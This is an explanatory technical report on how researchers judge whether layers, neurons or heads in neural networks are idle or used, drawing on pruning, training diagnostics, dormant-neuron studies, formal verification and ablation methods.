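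Another experiment kept the number of weights at 1.2 billion but spread them over 32 layers instead of 16. Average accuracy on two tests fell by half a point, and the effective share fell from 75% to 53%. Combining longer training texts, stronger weight decay, shared keys and values, and experts brought the effective share back to 75% and raised accuracy to 44.1%, more than four points above the 16-layer model. Whether extra depth helps can therefore depend on the training recipe.

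### How similar layers can lower the loss

The loss in Muhtar and colleagues' first experiment kept falling as they added layers, even though many of the added layers failed the test. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, explain how this could happen. They split the model-size term of the Chinchilla law into one term for the width m and one for the number of layers ℓ:

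L = L_0 + c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D

Here L_0, written as E in the earlier formula, is the loss that no model can avoid. Fitting this equation to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models gave α_ℓ = 1.2 ± 0.3. The part of the loss that depends on depth is therefore roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it.

Liu and colleagues considered three ways layers might produce this result. Each layer could build more abstract ideas from those in earlier layers, the layers could take small steps along a smooth path, or they could all make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel.

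In Pythia-410m, the middle layers made small and similar changes for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% stopped changing early and were mostly the first tokens of documents. This pattern does not fit the idea that layers build up abstractions, because simple tokens should then need fewer layers than difficult ones. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller change, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers in the model.

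To separate the other two possibilities, Liu and colleagues trained residual networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a random network with 128 layers. When every layer of the random network had the same weights, its computation followed a smooth path, and the exponent for the smaller networks rose to about 3 by the end of training runs that converged well. The exponent stayed near 1, as in language models, when the random network's layers had independent weights.

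The value of 1 follows from averaging. Suppose each of ℓ layers contributes 1/ℓ of the required change, with an independent error of a size proportional to 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

√ℓ × (1/ℓ) = 1/√ℓ

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives 1/ℓ. This resembles Veit and colleagues' description of image classifiers as collections of many short paths.

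If averaging explains the result, most layers are both redundant and functionally used. Training an 80-layer model with one layer fewer would make its depth term only about 1.3% larger, but training it with 40 layers would double the term. Averaging might also help explain why healing, the fine-tuning done after layers are deleted, works. Deleting a layer removes its share of the total change, and fine-tuning could make the remaining layers contribute slightly more, though there would still be fewer errors to average.

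Liu and colleagues did not derive their formula from first principles, and they can't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same exponent. They also allow that different groups of layers may do different jobs. When Pythia-12b completes a sentence about where the Space Needle is, one group of layers seems to retrieve information about the building and a later group to extract "Seattle". Averaging could happen within each group.

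### A layer that only looks idle

Averaging can't explain every layer that barely changes the stream. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, examined the score that many pruning methods use:

score of layer ℓ = 1 − average of cos(x_ℓ, x_(ℓ+1))

The score is averaged over tokens, and a layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged scores zero. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, has a very low score. But removing it cuts accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions falls to the level of guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues measure the drop relative to accuracy above guessing, so on questions with four options, a 66% drop would take a model from 70% to about 40%.

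They prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. For any finite set of distinct examples and any positive ε, there is a transformer that answers every example correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of ε. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

The proof works because later layers can amplify a tiny change. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, (10, 0), and a layer changes the second to 0.01 if the answer is yes and −0.01 if it is no. The layer's score is about 0.0000005. If the next layer multiplies the second number by a thousand, the final answer depends entirely on that tiny change. Other layers can get high scores by making large changes to numbers that don't affect the answer.

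Such cases also occur in trained models. Hinostroza and colleagues removed each of 28 middle layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and tested the models on ten tasks. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was moderate in Pythia (−0.46), weak in Mistral (−0.23) and very weak in OLMo (−0.15). The score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, compared with 96.4% for random ranking, although exact ranks are hard to get right when many layers have similar effects. In 53.6% of cases, the error was serious by the researchers' cutoff.

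The paper is stronger evidence against the cosine score than against pruning. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, choosing what to remove separately for each of eight tasks by its effect on accuracy. Average accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 67.5%, with no further training to heal the model. When they chose by cosine score instead, average accuracy fell to 59.5%.

They also found that fine-tuning after pruning, called healing, removes most of the difference between good and bad choices of which layers to cut. After healing, models that had lost a random quarter of their layers did nearly as well as models pruned with care. Good accuracy after healing is therefore weak evidence about whether the removed layers were doing useful work beforehand.

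### Needed for which task?

A layer that helps with one task can make little difference to another, or even reduce accuracy on it. In Hinostroza and colleagues' tests, removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematics instructions but only about 1% on programming ones. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics set but reduced it by about 6% on the programming set.

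Whether deeper layers seem necessary also depends on how the test is scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and gave the models MMLU questions. When the researchers scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops in accuracy.

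On a task that only required looking up a stored value, removing one of Llama-3.1-8B's first few layers lowered its score by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later layer had almost no effect. On GSM8K, by contrast, Qwen3-8B depended heavily on certain middle and late layers, including its last. In the worst cases, removing a single layer lowered its score by more than 50 points.

A model may also need different layers for different tokens. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that detects and skips the inactive layers for each token. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used an average of 53% of its layers while processing the question and 43% while writing the answer, and its score fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the corresponding averages were 64% and 72%.

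### Training with layers missing

Layer dropout makes layers optional on purpose. During training, the program skips each layer at random for some of the sequences in a batch. If p is the probability of skipping layer ℓ, the layer computes

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (M/(1 − p)) × F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where M is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p makes up for the missing contributions, so the layer's average effect stays the same. After training, every layer is switched on.

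Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, tested skipping layers during training in more than 2,400 runs, with models of up to 8.2 billion weights. A good setup skipped deeper layers more often than early ones and reduced skipping as training went on. Models trained this way reached a similar or lower validation loss in the same number of steps, with up to 25% less computation.

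In an early comparison without those refinements, layer dropout at a 10% rate raised the loss from 2.294 to 2.367 in a model with 271 million weights, and from 2.110 to 2.170 in one with 503 million.

These savings don't show that the finished model could do without any of its layers, and the same limit applies to the image classifier that Veit and colleagues trained on random subsets of its blocks. The language-model experiments do show that training can make a model tolerant of missing layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues skipped layers in models trained this way, the models got worse only gradually, and a higher average dropout rate during training made them more tolerant. So a model may survive the loss of a layer because of how its developers trained it, even if the layer normally does useful work.

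### What the disagreement is really about

Several of these findings sound contradictory only because researchers use different standards. A late layer could lower the loss by averaging out errors, as Liu and colleagues propose, and still be replaceable after fine-tuning, close enough to linear to fail Muhtar and colleagues' test, and irrelevant to later tokens. Whether such a layer is "unused" depends on the definition, but it is functionally used, since removing it raises the loss.

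Researchers disagree about whether models use more of their depth on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that they do, either on harder mathematics problems or on questions that require more reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion for tasks ranging from HellaSwag to competition mathematics.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They used short family stories in which the model must combine a chain of two to ten relationships to work out how two people are related. The answer is always a single token. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Models generally also used more layers to combine information from different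 tokens when the chain was longer.

Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited, but their test may be better suited to finding the effect than the earlier studies, which averaged over all the tokens in an answer. Many of those tokens may have been easy to predict even when the problem was hard. Fine-tuning on the stories made the effect clearer, especially when the models did not also have to preserve their general language ability.

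It is also unclear why ordinary language models don't make more use of their later layers. If growth of the residual stream is the main cause, a better architecture should help. But the training task may also be responsible. In a small experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained transformers on mathematics problems and found that models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers than models trained to predict the questions as well. The questions are largely unpredictable, so a model can at best estimate the probability of each possible next token accurately. Ordinary text also contains many unpredictable tokens, and late layers that do little except refine probabilities may be a reasonable response to them.

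## Which measurements expose an idle part, and when can they prove it dead?

Testing a model with each part removed takes many extra runs, so engineers usually start with measurements they can log during training. Most of these logs are meant to warn of runs that are about to fail. *Techniques for debugging neural networks* (jbetker, 2023) recommends plotting the norms (overall sizes) of gradients, weights and activations, mainly because spikes or steady growth can precede a breakdown. It adds that a deeply flawed network will often still "work", in that it does better than chance. An idle part usually appears in these plots as a low value, but low values also have many harmless causes.

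The table lists seven common checks. For a component c, w_c is its weights, g_c is their gradient, Δw_c is their change in one step, and F_c(x) is the component's output on input x. For a ReLU neuron, z is the input to the ReLU. For a probe, h is the list of activations it takes as input.

| Check | What it computes | Sense of "used" it tests | Idle part it can miss | Useful part it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
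| Unused-parameter check | whether w_c has a gradient at all | connected to the loss | a ReLU neuron that is off on every input | an expert that got no tokens in this batch |
| Gradient norm | ‖g_c‖ | receives gradient | dead neurons inside a busy layer | a feature that has finished learning |
| Update ratio | ‖Δw_c‖ / ‖w_c‖ | gets updated | a part that Adam moves on noise alone | a frozen layer that carries the signal |
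| Weight norm | ‖w_c‖ | none directly | a dead neuron in a run without weight decay | a neuron with small incoming but large outgoing weights |
| Firing rate | share of inputs with z > 0 | produces a varying signal | a unit that no later layer reads | a detector for rare text |
| Output norm | average of ‖F_c(x)‖ | produces a signal | a unit with a constant output | a layer whose small output later layers amplify |
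| Linear probe | accuracy of softmax(W h + b) | output varies with a chosen property | a layer whose information goes unread | a layer that encodes the property nonlinearly |

### Gradients and updates

The unused-parameter check is the most clear-cut of the seven, but it tests the least. After a backward pass, PyTorch leaves the gradient of an unconnected weight empty, so a short loop can list every such weight, including those in a forgotten layer. It won't list a dead ReLU neuron, which is connected and has a gradient of zeros. Mixture-of-experts layers can cause false alarms, because in many programs an expert that receives no tokens is left out of the calculation for that batch. Repeating the check over several batches reduces these false alarms.

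Gradient norms test more, but logs often contain only one norm per layer or weight matrix. If 500 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer of Pythia-70m were dead and the others all had gradients of equal size, the layer's gradient norm would be only 13% lower than if every neuron were alive.

A component can also have a small gradient because it has finished learning. Suppose only two next tokens are plausible, and one neuron raises the correct token's score by 6.9, which raises its probability from 50% to 99.9%. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score is the probability minus one, or −0.001, so almost no gradient reaches the neuron. But removing the neuron would raise the loss from 0.001 to 0.69 nats.

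He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way around this. They train agents to choose the picture quality of streamed video, and they measure how strongly the network's outputs respond to a neuron's weights, instead of how strongly the loss responds. In the two-token example, the correct token's score still depends heavily on the neuron, so this measure would be large. (For a language model, one would have to use the scores. The probabilities always add up to one, so their sum has no gradient.)

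The update ratio shows how fast a component's weights are changing. A common rule of thumb puts a healthy ratio at around 0.001 per step. But Adam can produce a normal-looking ratio from almost nothing, because it divides a running average of the gradients by their typical size. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, positive as often as negative, then at Adam's usual setting a typical step is

√((1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9)) ≈ 0.23

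times the learning rate. The size of the noise cancels out, unless it is so faint that a tiny constant in Adam's formula takes over. An idle component can therefore keep moving at a respectable speed without learning anything.

The ratio also depends on whether the program computes it from the step the optimizer calculated or from the stored weights before and after that step. In bfloat16, a weight with a textbook ratio of 0.001 would not change, because rounding cancels steps that small.

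### Weight norms

The size of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights is a poor measure, on its own, of how much the network uses the neuron. Multiplying those weights and the neuron's bias by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, leaves the network's output unchanged. The product of the incoming and outgoing weight norms is a better measure, but it still doesn't show whether the neuron ever fires.

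*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) compared eight training methods on image classifiers that learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 a few at a time, using the same architecture and weight decay throughout. Methods that left more neurons dormant generally ended with smaller weights (a rank correlation of −0.95), although researchers have often linked growing weights to networks losing their ability to learn. Dormant neurons get no gradient, so nothing offsets weight decay as it shrinks their weights. On a second benchmark, the size of the weights mostly reflected whether a network used batch normalization.

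Shrinking weights can also be a normal part of training. Conjecture found that the norms of Pythia's feed-forward weights rose quickly, peaked and then declined, although in the largest model they mostly leveled off. Its researchers suspected that weight decay caused the decline. They suggested that an increase in the scale of the normalization layers, which is usually exempt from weight decay, might compensate for the smaller weights.

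### Firing rates and output sizes

The firing rate of a ReLU unit is the share of inputs on which it is active. Robine and colleagues treat both extremes as a loss of capacity. A unit that fires on almost no inputs is dead or dormant, while one that fires on nearly all of them acts as a linear function and adds no curvature. They measure how much a unit's on/off state varies by its entropy in bits:

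H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the firing rate. The entropy is 1 bit at a rate of 50% but only 0.08 bits at 1%.

To test the idea, they shifted each neuron's threshold during training to keep its firing rate near 50%. This raised the accuracy of ReLU networks by about one percentage point in a long series of tasks that each required telling two kinds of image apart. But 50% would be a poor standard for language models, because the ReLU model that Cetin and colleagues trained lost almost no accuracy with an average firing rate of about 0.5%.

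A fixed bias could replace a unit that always gives the same output, yet the unit can still have a firing rate of 100%, a normal output norm and a nonzero gradient. Logging the standard deviation of its output as well as the size would expose it.

The output norm also depends on where the program measures it. If a dead branch adds nothing to a residual stream with norm 10, the norm just after the addition is still 10. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Liu, Wu and colleagues give this mixing of branches as one reason activations are misleading in modern networks. Another is normalization, which rescales a whole layer's values so that they no longer reflect what each neuron did. Activation functions other than ReLU are also a problem. For example, a tanh unit outputs zero where its slope is steepest, so an output near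 zero doesn't mean that the unit has stopped learning.

### What a probe can find

In a transformer, a single probe on the residual stream can't show that a layer is dead. If layer 4 adds nothing, the stream is the same before and after it, so a probe will be equally accurate at both points. Alain and Bengio's probes could expose their idle segment because it had no skip connections inside it. Testing a transformer layer requires probing what the layer adds, or measuring how much more accurate a probe is after the layer than before it.

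Even then, success shows only that the information is present. Later layers may ignore it, like the unused sum in the hand-built adding network.

A probe can also fail on a useful layer. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the next layer has to compute whether they match. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, and one trained on the usual loss does no better than chance. But the next layer can compute the answer with just two ReLUs, since ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) is 2 if the numbers match and 0 if they don't.

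### Activations or gradients?

Much of the recent work on detecting idle neurons comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. The usual test there is the activation score from *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*:

activation score of neuron i = (average of |h_i|) / (average of the same quantity over the layer)

where h_i is the neuron's output. Liu and colleagues keep the form of this test but replace the output with a gradient:

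gradient score of neuron i = (average size of the neuron's gradient) / (average of the same quantity over the layer)

One experiment compared the two scores in an agent that controls a simulated dog, using a network with skip connections and normalization. Resetting neurons with low activation scores affected many that were still learning strongly and missed many that had stopped. Removing neurons with low gradient scores hardly changed the agent's performance. In a plain ReLU network trained on CIFAR-100, the two scores worked about equally well.

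The gradient score depends on where the program measures the gradient. At the output of a dead ReLU neuron, the gradient can be large, because changing that output would change the loss. At the ReLU's input the gradient is zero, so it is also zero for the incoming weights. A program that logged gradients at the neurons' outputs could therefore count dead neurons as working.

He and Liu flag a neuron only if both its activation and its gradient are low, and Qiu and colleagues use the same rule for their drones. The rule does not flag a neuron that has stopped changing but still produces a strong output, or a quiet neuron that training is still changing. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, resetting only the neurons that were low on both measures kept the dormant share at 10–20%, versus 40–45% without resets, and improved the drones' score by about 25%.

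The activation test flagged far more of the drone network's neurons than the gradient test did, but that gap may partly reflect the thresholds. A neuron counted as dormant if its activation was below half the layer's average, but as silent only if its gradient was below 8% of the average. In one layer, both tests flagged about 62% of the neurons. The results also depended on which drone's observations went into the network. The three drones shared one network, yet at any time, 5% to 18% of the neurons in the layers that choose actions were dormant for at least one drone but not for all three.

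Resetting neurons based on activation alone can increase the number of dormant neurons. In Robine and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, networks whose dormant neurons were reset ended with 62% of neurons dormant, compared with 50% for networks without intervention.

### Why dead units seldom recover

A network has lost plasticity if, after some training, it learns new things less well than a fresh network of the same design. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this loss by proving that gradient descent can't leave certain regions of weight space once it enters them.

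One such region contains frozen units, which have a slope of zero on every input they receive. Examples are dead ReLUs and, in practice, tanh units whose weights are so large that their output is always close to 1 or −1. The proof applies only if the unit stays frozen on every input it receives, so changes in earlier layers might still unfreeze it.

The other kind of region contains cloned units. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights compute the same activation and receive the same gradient, so every training step changes them equally. Joudaki and colleagues also prove this for looser duplication, where only certain sums of weights have to match. Momentum and Adam don't separate the clones, although weight decay sometimes can.

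To test this, they took a trained network and doubled its width by copying units, so that the larger network computed the same function as before. Under ordinary gradient descent, the copies stayed identical, and the larger network could do no more than the smaller one. The copies drifted apart when units were randomly switched off during training (dropout), or after a single step with added noise 1% as large as the gradient. Vision transformers also left the duplicated state after a small disturbance, but didn't move far from it.

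Cloned units would pass all seven checks because they receive gradients, change at every step, fire and carry information, even though half of them are redundant. Comparing activations across units would reveal the copies.

Experiments mostly show that dead units stay dead, at least when the task keeps changing. Liu and colleagues picked 1,000 neurons with very low gradient scores early in an agent's training, and none of those scores later rose above the threshold. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that dormant neurons in game-playing agents tended to remain dormant, and that removing them during training did not lower the agents' game scores.

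The same paper also suggests why this may not apply to every network. On CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training, so some of them must have recovered. When the researchers shuffled the labels from time to time, the number jumped at each shuffle. Language-model pretraining is closer to the fixed-label case, since the right next token for a given text doesn't change. Dormancy may therefore be less permanent in language models than in game-playing agents. But the neurons that Muon starved in the Tilde researchers' largest model never recovered, even though the task stayed the same.

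### What silence on a sample proves

Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction r of all tokens. The chance that it stays silent on n independent tokens is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives

r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a neuron never fires on n tokens, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is about 3/n. For the 20 million tokens that Voita and colleagues used, the bound is 1.5 in 10 million. A neuron firing at that rate would still fire about 27,000 times in a training set of 180 billion tokens, roughly the size of OPT's.

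A neuron at this limit could still be learning. With two million tokens per batch, it would fire in about a quarter of the batches and receive a gradient each time. But it could hardly affect the training loss, because it would matter only for the rare text that activates it. Even if each firing lowered the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss would fall by less than a millionth of a nat.

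The bound applies to one neuron chosen in advance. In some layers of the largest OPT model, at least 25,000 neurons were silent, and a few of those could have higher firing rates and have stayed silent by luck. A bound that holds for all 25,000 at once with 95% confidence is

ln(25,000 / 0.05) / n ≈ 13/n

which allows about 118,000 firings per neuron in the same training set.

Real tokens are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. A neuron that responds to chess notation may fire hundreds of times in one document and never in the next thousand. Counting documents instead of tokens is safer. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the sample contains only 20,000 documents, and the bound becomes 3 in 20,000. The training set would then have 180 million documents, and up to 27,000 of them could each activate the neuron many times.

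All these bounds also assume that the sample comes from the same mixture of text as the data of interest. If the sample contains no Tamil, a part that is inactive throughout the sample may still be active on Tamil text.

When new data come from the same source, a neuron's silence on a large sample is a good guide to whether it will stay silent. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) searched small image classifiers for neurons that were always off or always on across the training images. About 32% of neurons in the MNIST classifiers and 41–42% in the CIFAR classifiers met this condition. Only about 1% of those neurons changed state on the test images.

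### Proving that a neuron is off

For a small ReLU network, mixed-integer linear programming can prove that a neuron is off for every input in a given region, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, including untested ones. This method finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, describe each ReLU neuron with an on/off variable z. Let g be the number that goes into the ReLU, u the neuron's output, s the amount by which g falls below zero, and H a number at least as large as u or s can get. The constraints are

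- g = (incoming weights) · (outputs of the previous layer) + bias
- g = u − s
- 0 ≤ u ≤ H × z
- 0 ≤ s ≤ H × (1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

If z is 1, then s is zero and the output u equals g. If z is 0, then u is zero and g can't be positive. These are the two states of a ReLU. To test a neuron, the solver applies these constraints to all the earlier layers and searches for the input that maximizes the neuron's own g. If the maximum is zero or less, the neuron is off throughout the region.

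For example, let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and take the neuron

ReLU( ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5 )

Each inner ReLU can reach 1, so a rough upper bound on the outer neuron's input is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which leaves open whether the neuron ever fires. But the inner ReLUs can't both be positive at once. The on/off variables account for this and give the true maximum, 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the neuron is dead for every x in the range.

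Serra and colleagues applied the method to MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons. The analysis took about half a minute for the smallest networks and about seven minutes for the largest. In networks trained without a penalty on weight size, the method couldn't prove any neuron dead. With a mild penalty on the absolute size of the weights, it removed about 30 of the 200 neurons in the largest networks without changing any output. These networks were also slightly more accurate than those trained without the penalty (98.14% versus 98.00%).

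Failing to prove that a neuron is dead doesn't show that the network uses it. Almost all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 look like static, and a neuron that fires only on static is useless for reading digits. Testing a smaller region of images is more realistic, but the proof then covers fewer inputs. The 2021 paper tried limiting the total brightness of the image to the range seen in the data, which also made the analysis somewhat faster.

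That paper's main advance was to test all neurons together. Two inputs are enough to show that a neuron can be both on and off, but proving that it never changes state requires covering every input. The program first runs the training images and sets aside every neuron that is on for some images and off for others. The solver then searches for inputs that put as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet seen. Once it proves that no such input exists, every neuron that still remains is permanently on or off. On CIFAR-10, this was typically 183 times faster than the earlier approach.

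The proofs can also be used to test whether weight norms identify dead neurons. Some connections of provably dead neurons had such large weights that a method removing the smallest weights first would have reached them only after cutting about 99% of the network.

### How large a network can a proof cover?

The largest networks in the 2021 experiments had five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. The researchers stopped enlarging the networks when most runs on MNIST took more than three hours. The largest OPT model has more than two million feed-forward neurons, over a thousand times as many as the widest of these networks.

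Faster computers alone won't close this gap. Whether a neuron can ever fire is a case of the reachability problem, which asks whether some allowed input leads to a given kind of output. The problem is NP-complete, meaning a proposed input is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly for every network. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that this is true even for networks with just one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the same for networks that use only ReLUs.

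The difficulty comes from neurons that could be either on or off within the region. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that the worst-case computation for an exact method grows like 2^U, where U is the number of such neurons. A hundred of them have about 10^30 on/off patterns. Many networks are much easier than the worst case, because a solver can rule out large groups of patterns at once.

Current tools rely more on bounds, which take less computation. If a rigorous upper bound on a neuron's input is below zero, the neuron is off throughout the region, but if the bound is above zero, the neuron may still be off throughout. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses such bounds alongside a sample of inputs. It calls a neuron "almost stable" if it is in the same state on, for example, at least 99% of the sampled inputs. It then shifts the biases of these neurons to make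 them fully stable, which simplifies the network but can change its outputs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. It uses graphics processors to compute bounds, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. It can handle transformers, but a typical competition problem is to determine whether any small change to one image could alter the network's answer. A proof about such a small region doesn't show that a neuron is dead on all realistic inputs.

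Some neurons in a language model can be tested exactly without a solver, because the vocabulary is finite. Conjecture points out that the first feed-forward block in models built like Pythia works directly on the token embeddings, before any attention. Each first-layer neuron's activation therefore depends only on the current token. For Pythia-70m, a program could compute all 2,048 activations for all 50,254 tokens, about 103 million numbers, and list every neuron whose activation always stays near zero. From the second layer on, a neuron's input also depends on the earlier tokens, so the test would have to cover sequences of tokens, and there are 127 trillion possible sequences of three.

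## What does removing a part show, and what does it miss?

Most components of a trained model produce some output and can't be proven to be off. The usual way to test whether the model uses them is ablation, which means replacing a component's output and measuring the effect. The result depends on what replaces the output and on which other components are still working.

### What to put in its place

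Let c(x) be the component's normal output on input x, and let L(x, r) be the model's loss on x when r replaces c(x). E is the average over inputs.

| Ablation | Loss after ablation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | E L(x, 0) | How well does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | E L(x, m), with m = E c(x) | How well does it do if the component always gives its average output? |
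| Resample | E L(x, c(x′)), with x′ another random input | How well does it do if the component responds to the wrong input? |
| Optimal | the minimum over r of E L(x, r) | How well could it do without any information from the component? |

Subtracting the normal loss gives the change Δ.

For example, suppose a component outputs 4 or 6 equally often, the rest of the network passes that number on as the correct answer, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is then 26 under zero ablation, 1 under mean ablation, 2 under resample ablation and 1 under optimal ablation. Losing the information about whether the answer is 4 or 6 adds only 1 to the loss. The other 25 under zero ablation comes from removing a constant 5, which a fixed bias could have supplied.

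Mean ablation can mislead too. Suppose the component outputs −1 or 1, with an average of 0, and later layers use only the square of its output, which is always 1. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, so the square becomes 0 and the loss rises by 1. Resampling doesn't change the loss, because the square is still 1.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the input, and it may also cause errors in later layers by resembling a different input or creating a combination of values they never received in training. They call the second kind of harm spoofing. All four methods delete all the information the component carries about the input, so the one with the lowest loss includes the least harm from spoofing. Optimal ablation always has the lowest loss, because the average loss over several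 replacement values can't be lower than the loss for the best single value.

No formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Ann". For the median head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. For a typical component, at least two thirds of the damage measured by the other three methods therefore came from the replacement value.

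One version of the removal test measures the loss against the full model's own predictions instead of the right answers. Any change then counts as damage, so it can't reveal a component that makes the model worse.

### When either of two parts is enough

Even with a perfect replacement value, removing one part at a time can make two parts both look unused when either can do the other's job. Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), with a = b = 1, and removing a part sets it to 0. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

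Shapley values, an idea from game theory, share the credit between them. The method adds the parts in every possible order, records how much each one raises the output when it arrives, and averages. If v(S) is the output when only the parts in the set S are working, part i out of n gets

φ_i = the sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

In the example, whichever part is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each part's share is ½. The shares add up to the full output. With 144 heads there are about 2 × 10^43 sets, so in practice a program has to estimate the values from a sample.

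However, a part's Shapley value doesn't show whether the network needs that part. If the output is min(a, b) instead, removing either part destroys the output, yet the Shapley values are again ½ and ½. And if a is 1 and b is 0.9 in the max example, b has a Shapley value of 0.45 even though it has no effect on the intact network's output.

The interaction between the parts does separate these cases. It is the damage from removing both minus the damage from removing each alone, so it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for max and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for min. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of replacing any set of components is the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. A set of 26 heads has 67,108,837 such subsets, so single effects may be of little use for predicting the joint effect.

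Replacing the outputs of more attention heads can have a smaller effect than replacing fewer. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, researchers replaced heads' outputs with those from a prompt containing other names, then measured the change in the margin between the right name's score and the wrong name's. The margin fell by 3.68 when they replaced all 144 heads, and by more when they replaced only the 26 heads that had been linked to the task.

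Running the test in both directions is a check that takes less compute. In noising, researchers put one component's output from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt. In denoising, they put its output from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one. In the max example, noising gives each part an importance of 0, while denoising gives each an importance of 1, because restoring either part restores the output. For min, the results are reversed.

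Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one and by the effect of restoring it. The two rankings nearly agreed when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names (a rank correlation of 0.92), and agreed much less when the prompts differed more (0.51). In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15. A head that scores low on both tests is more likely to be idle, but it could still matter. For example, if the output is 1 when at least two of three parts work and 0 otherwise, removing one part while the other two work changes nothing, and neither does restoring one while the other two are broken.

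### Components that compensate

In a real network, later components also change their outputs after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. They compared it with the total effect, which is the change in that score after they ablated the layer and let later layers respond.

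On 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, the total effect of an ablation was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the score. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. This partial recovery is called self-repair. It occurred in Chinchilla even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which earlier work on GPT-2 small had suggested as a possible cause.

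Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair in every model family they tried, though it was incomplete on average. The rest of the model could make up for almost none of a head's effect on one token and more than all of it on another.

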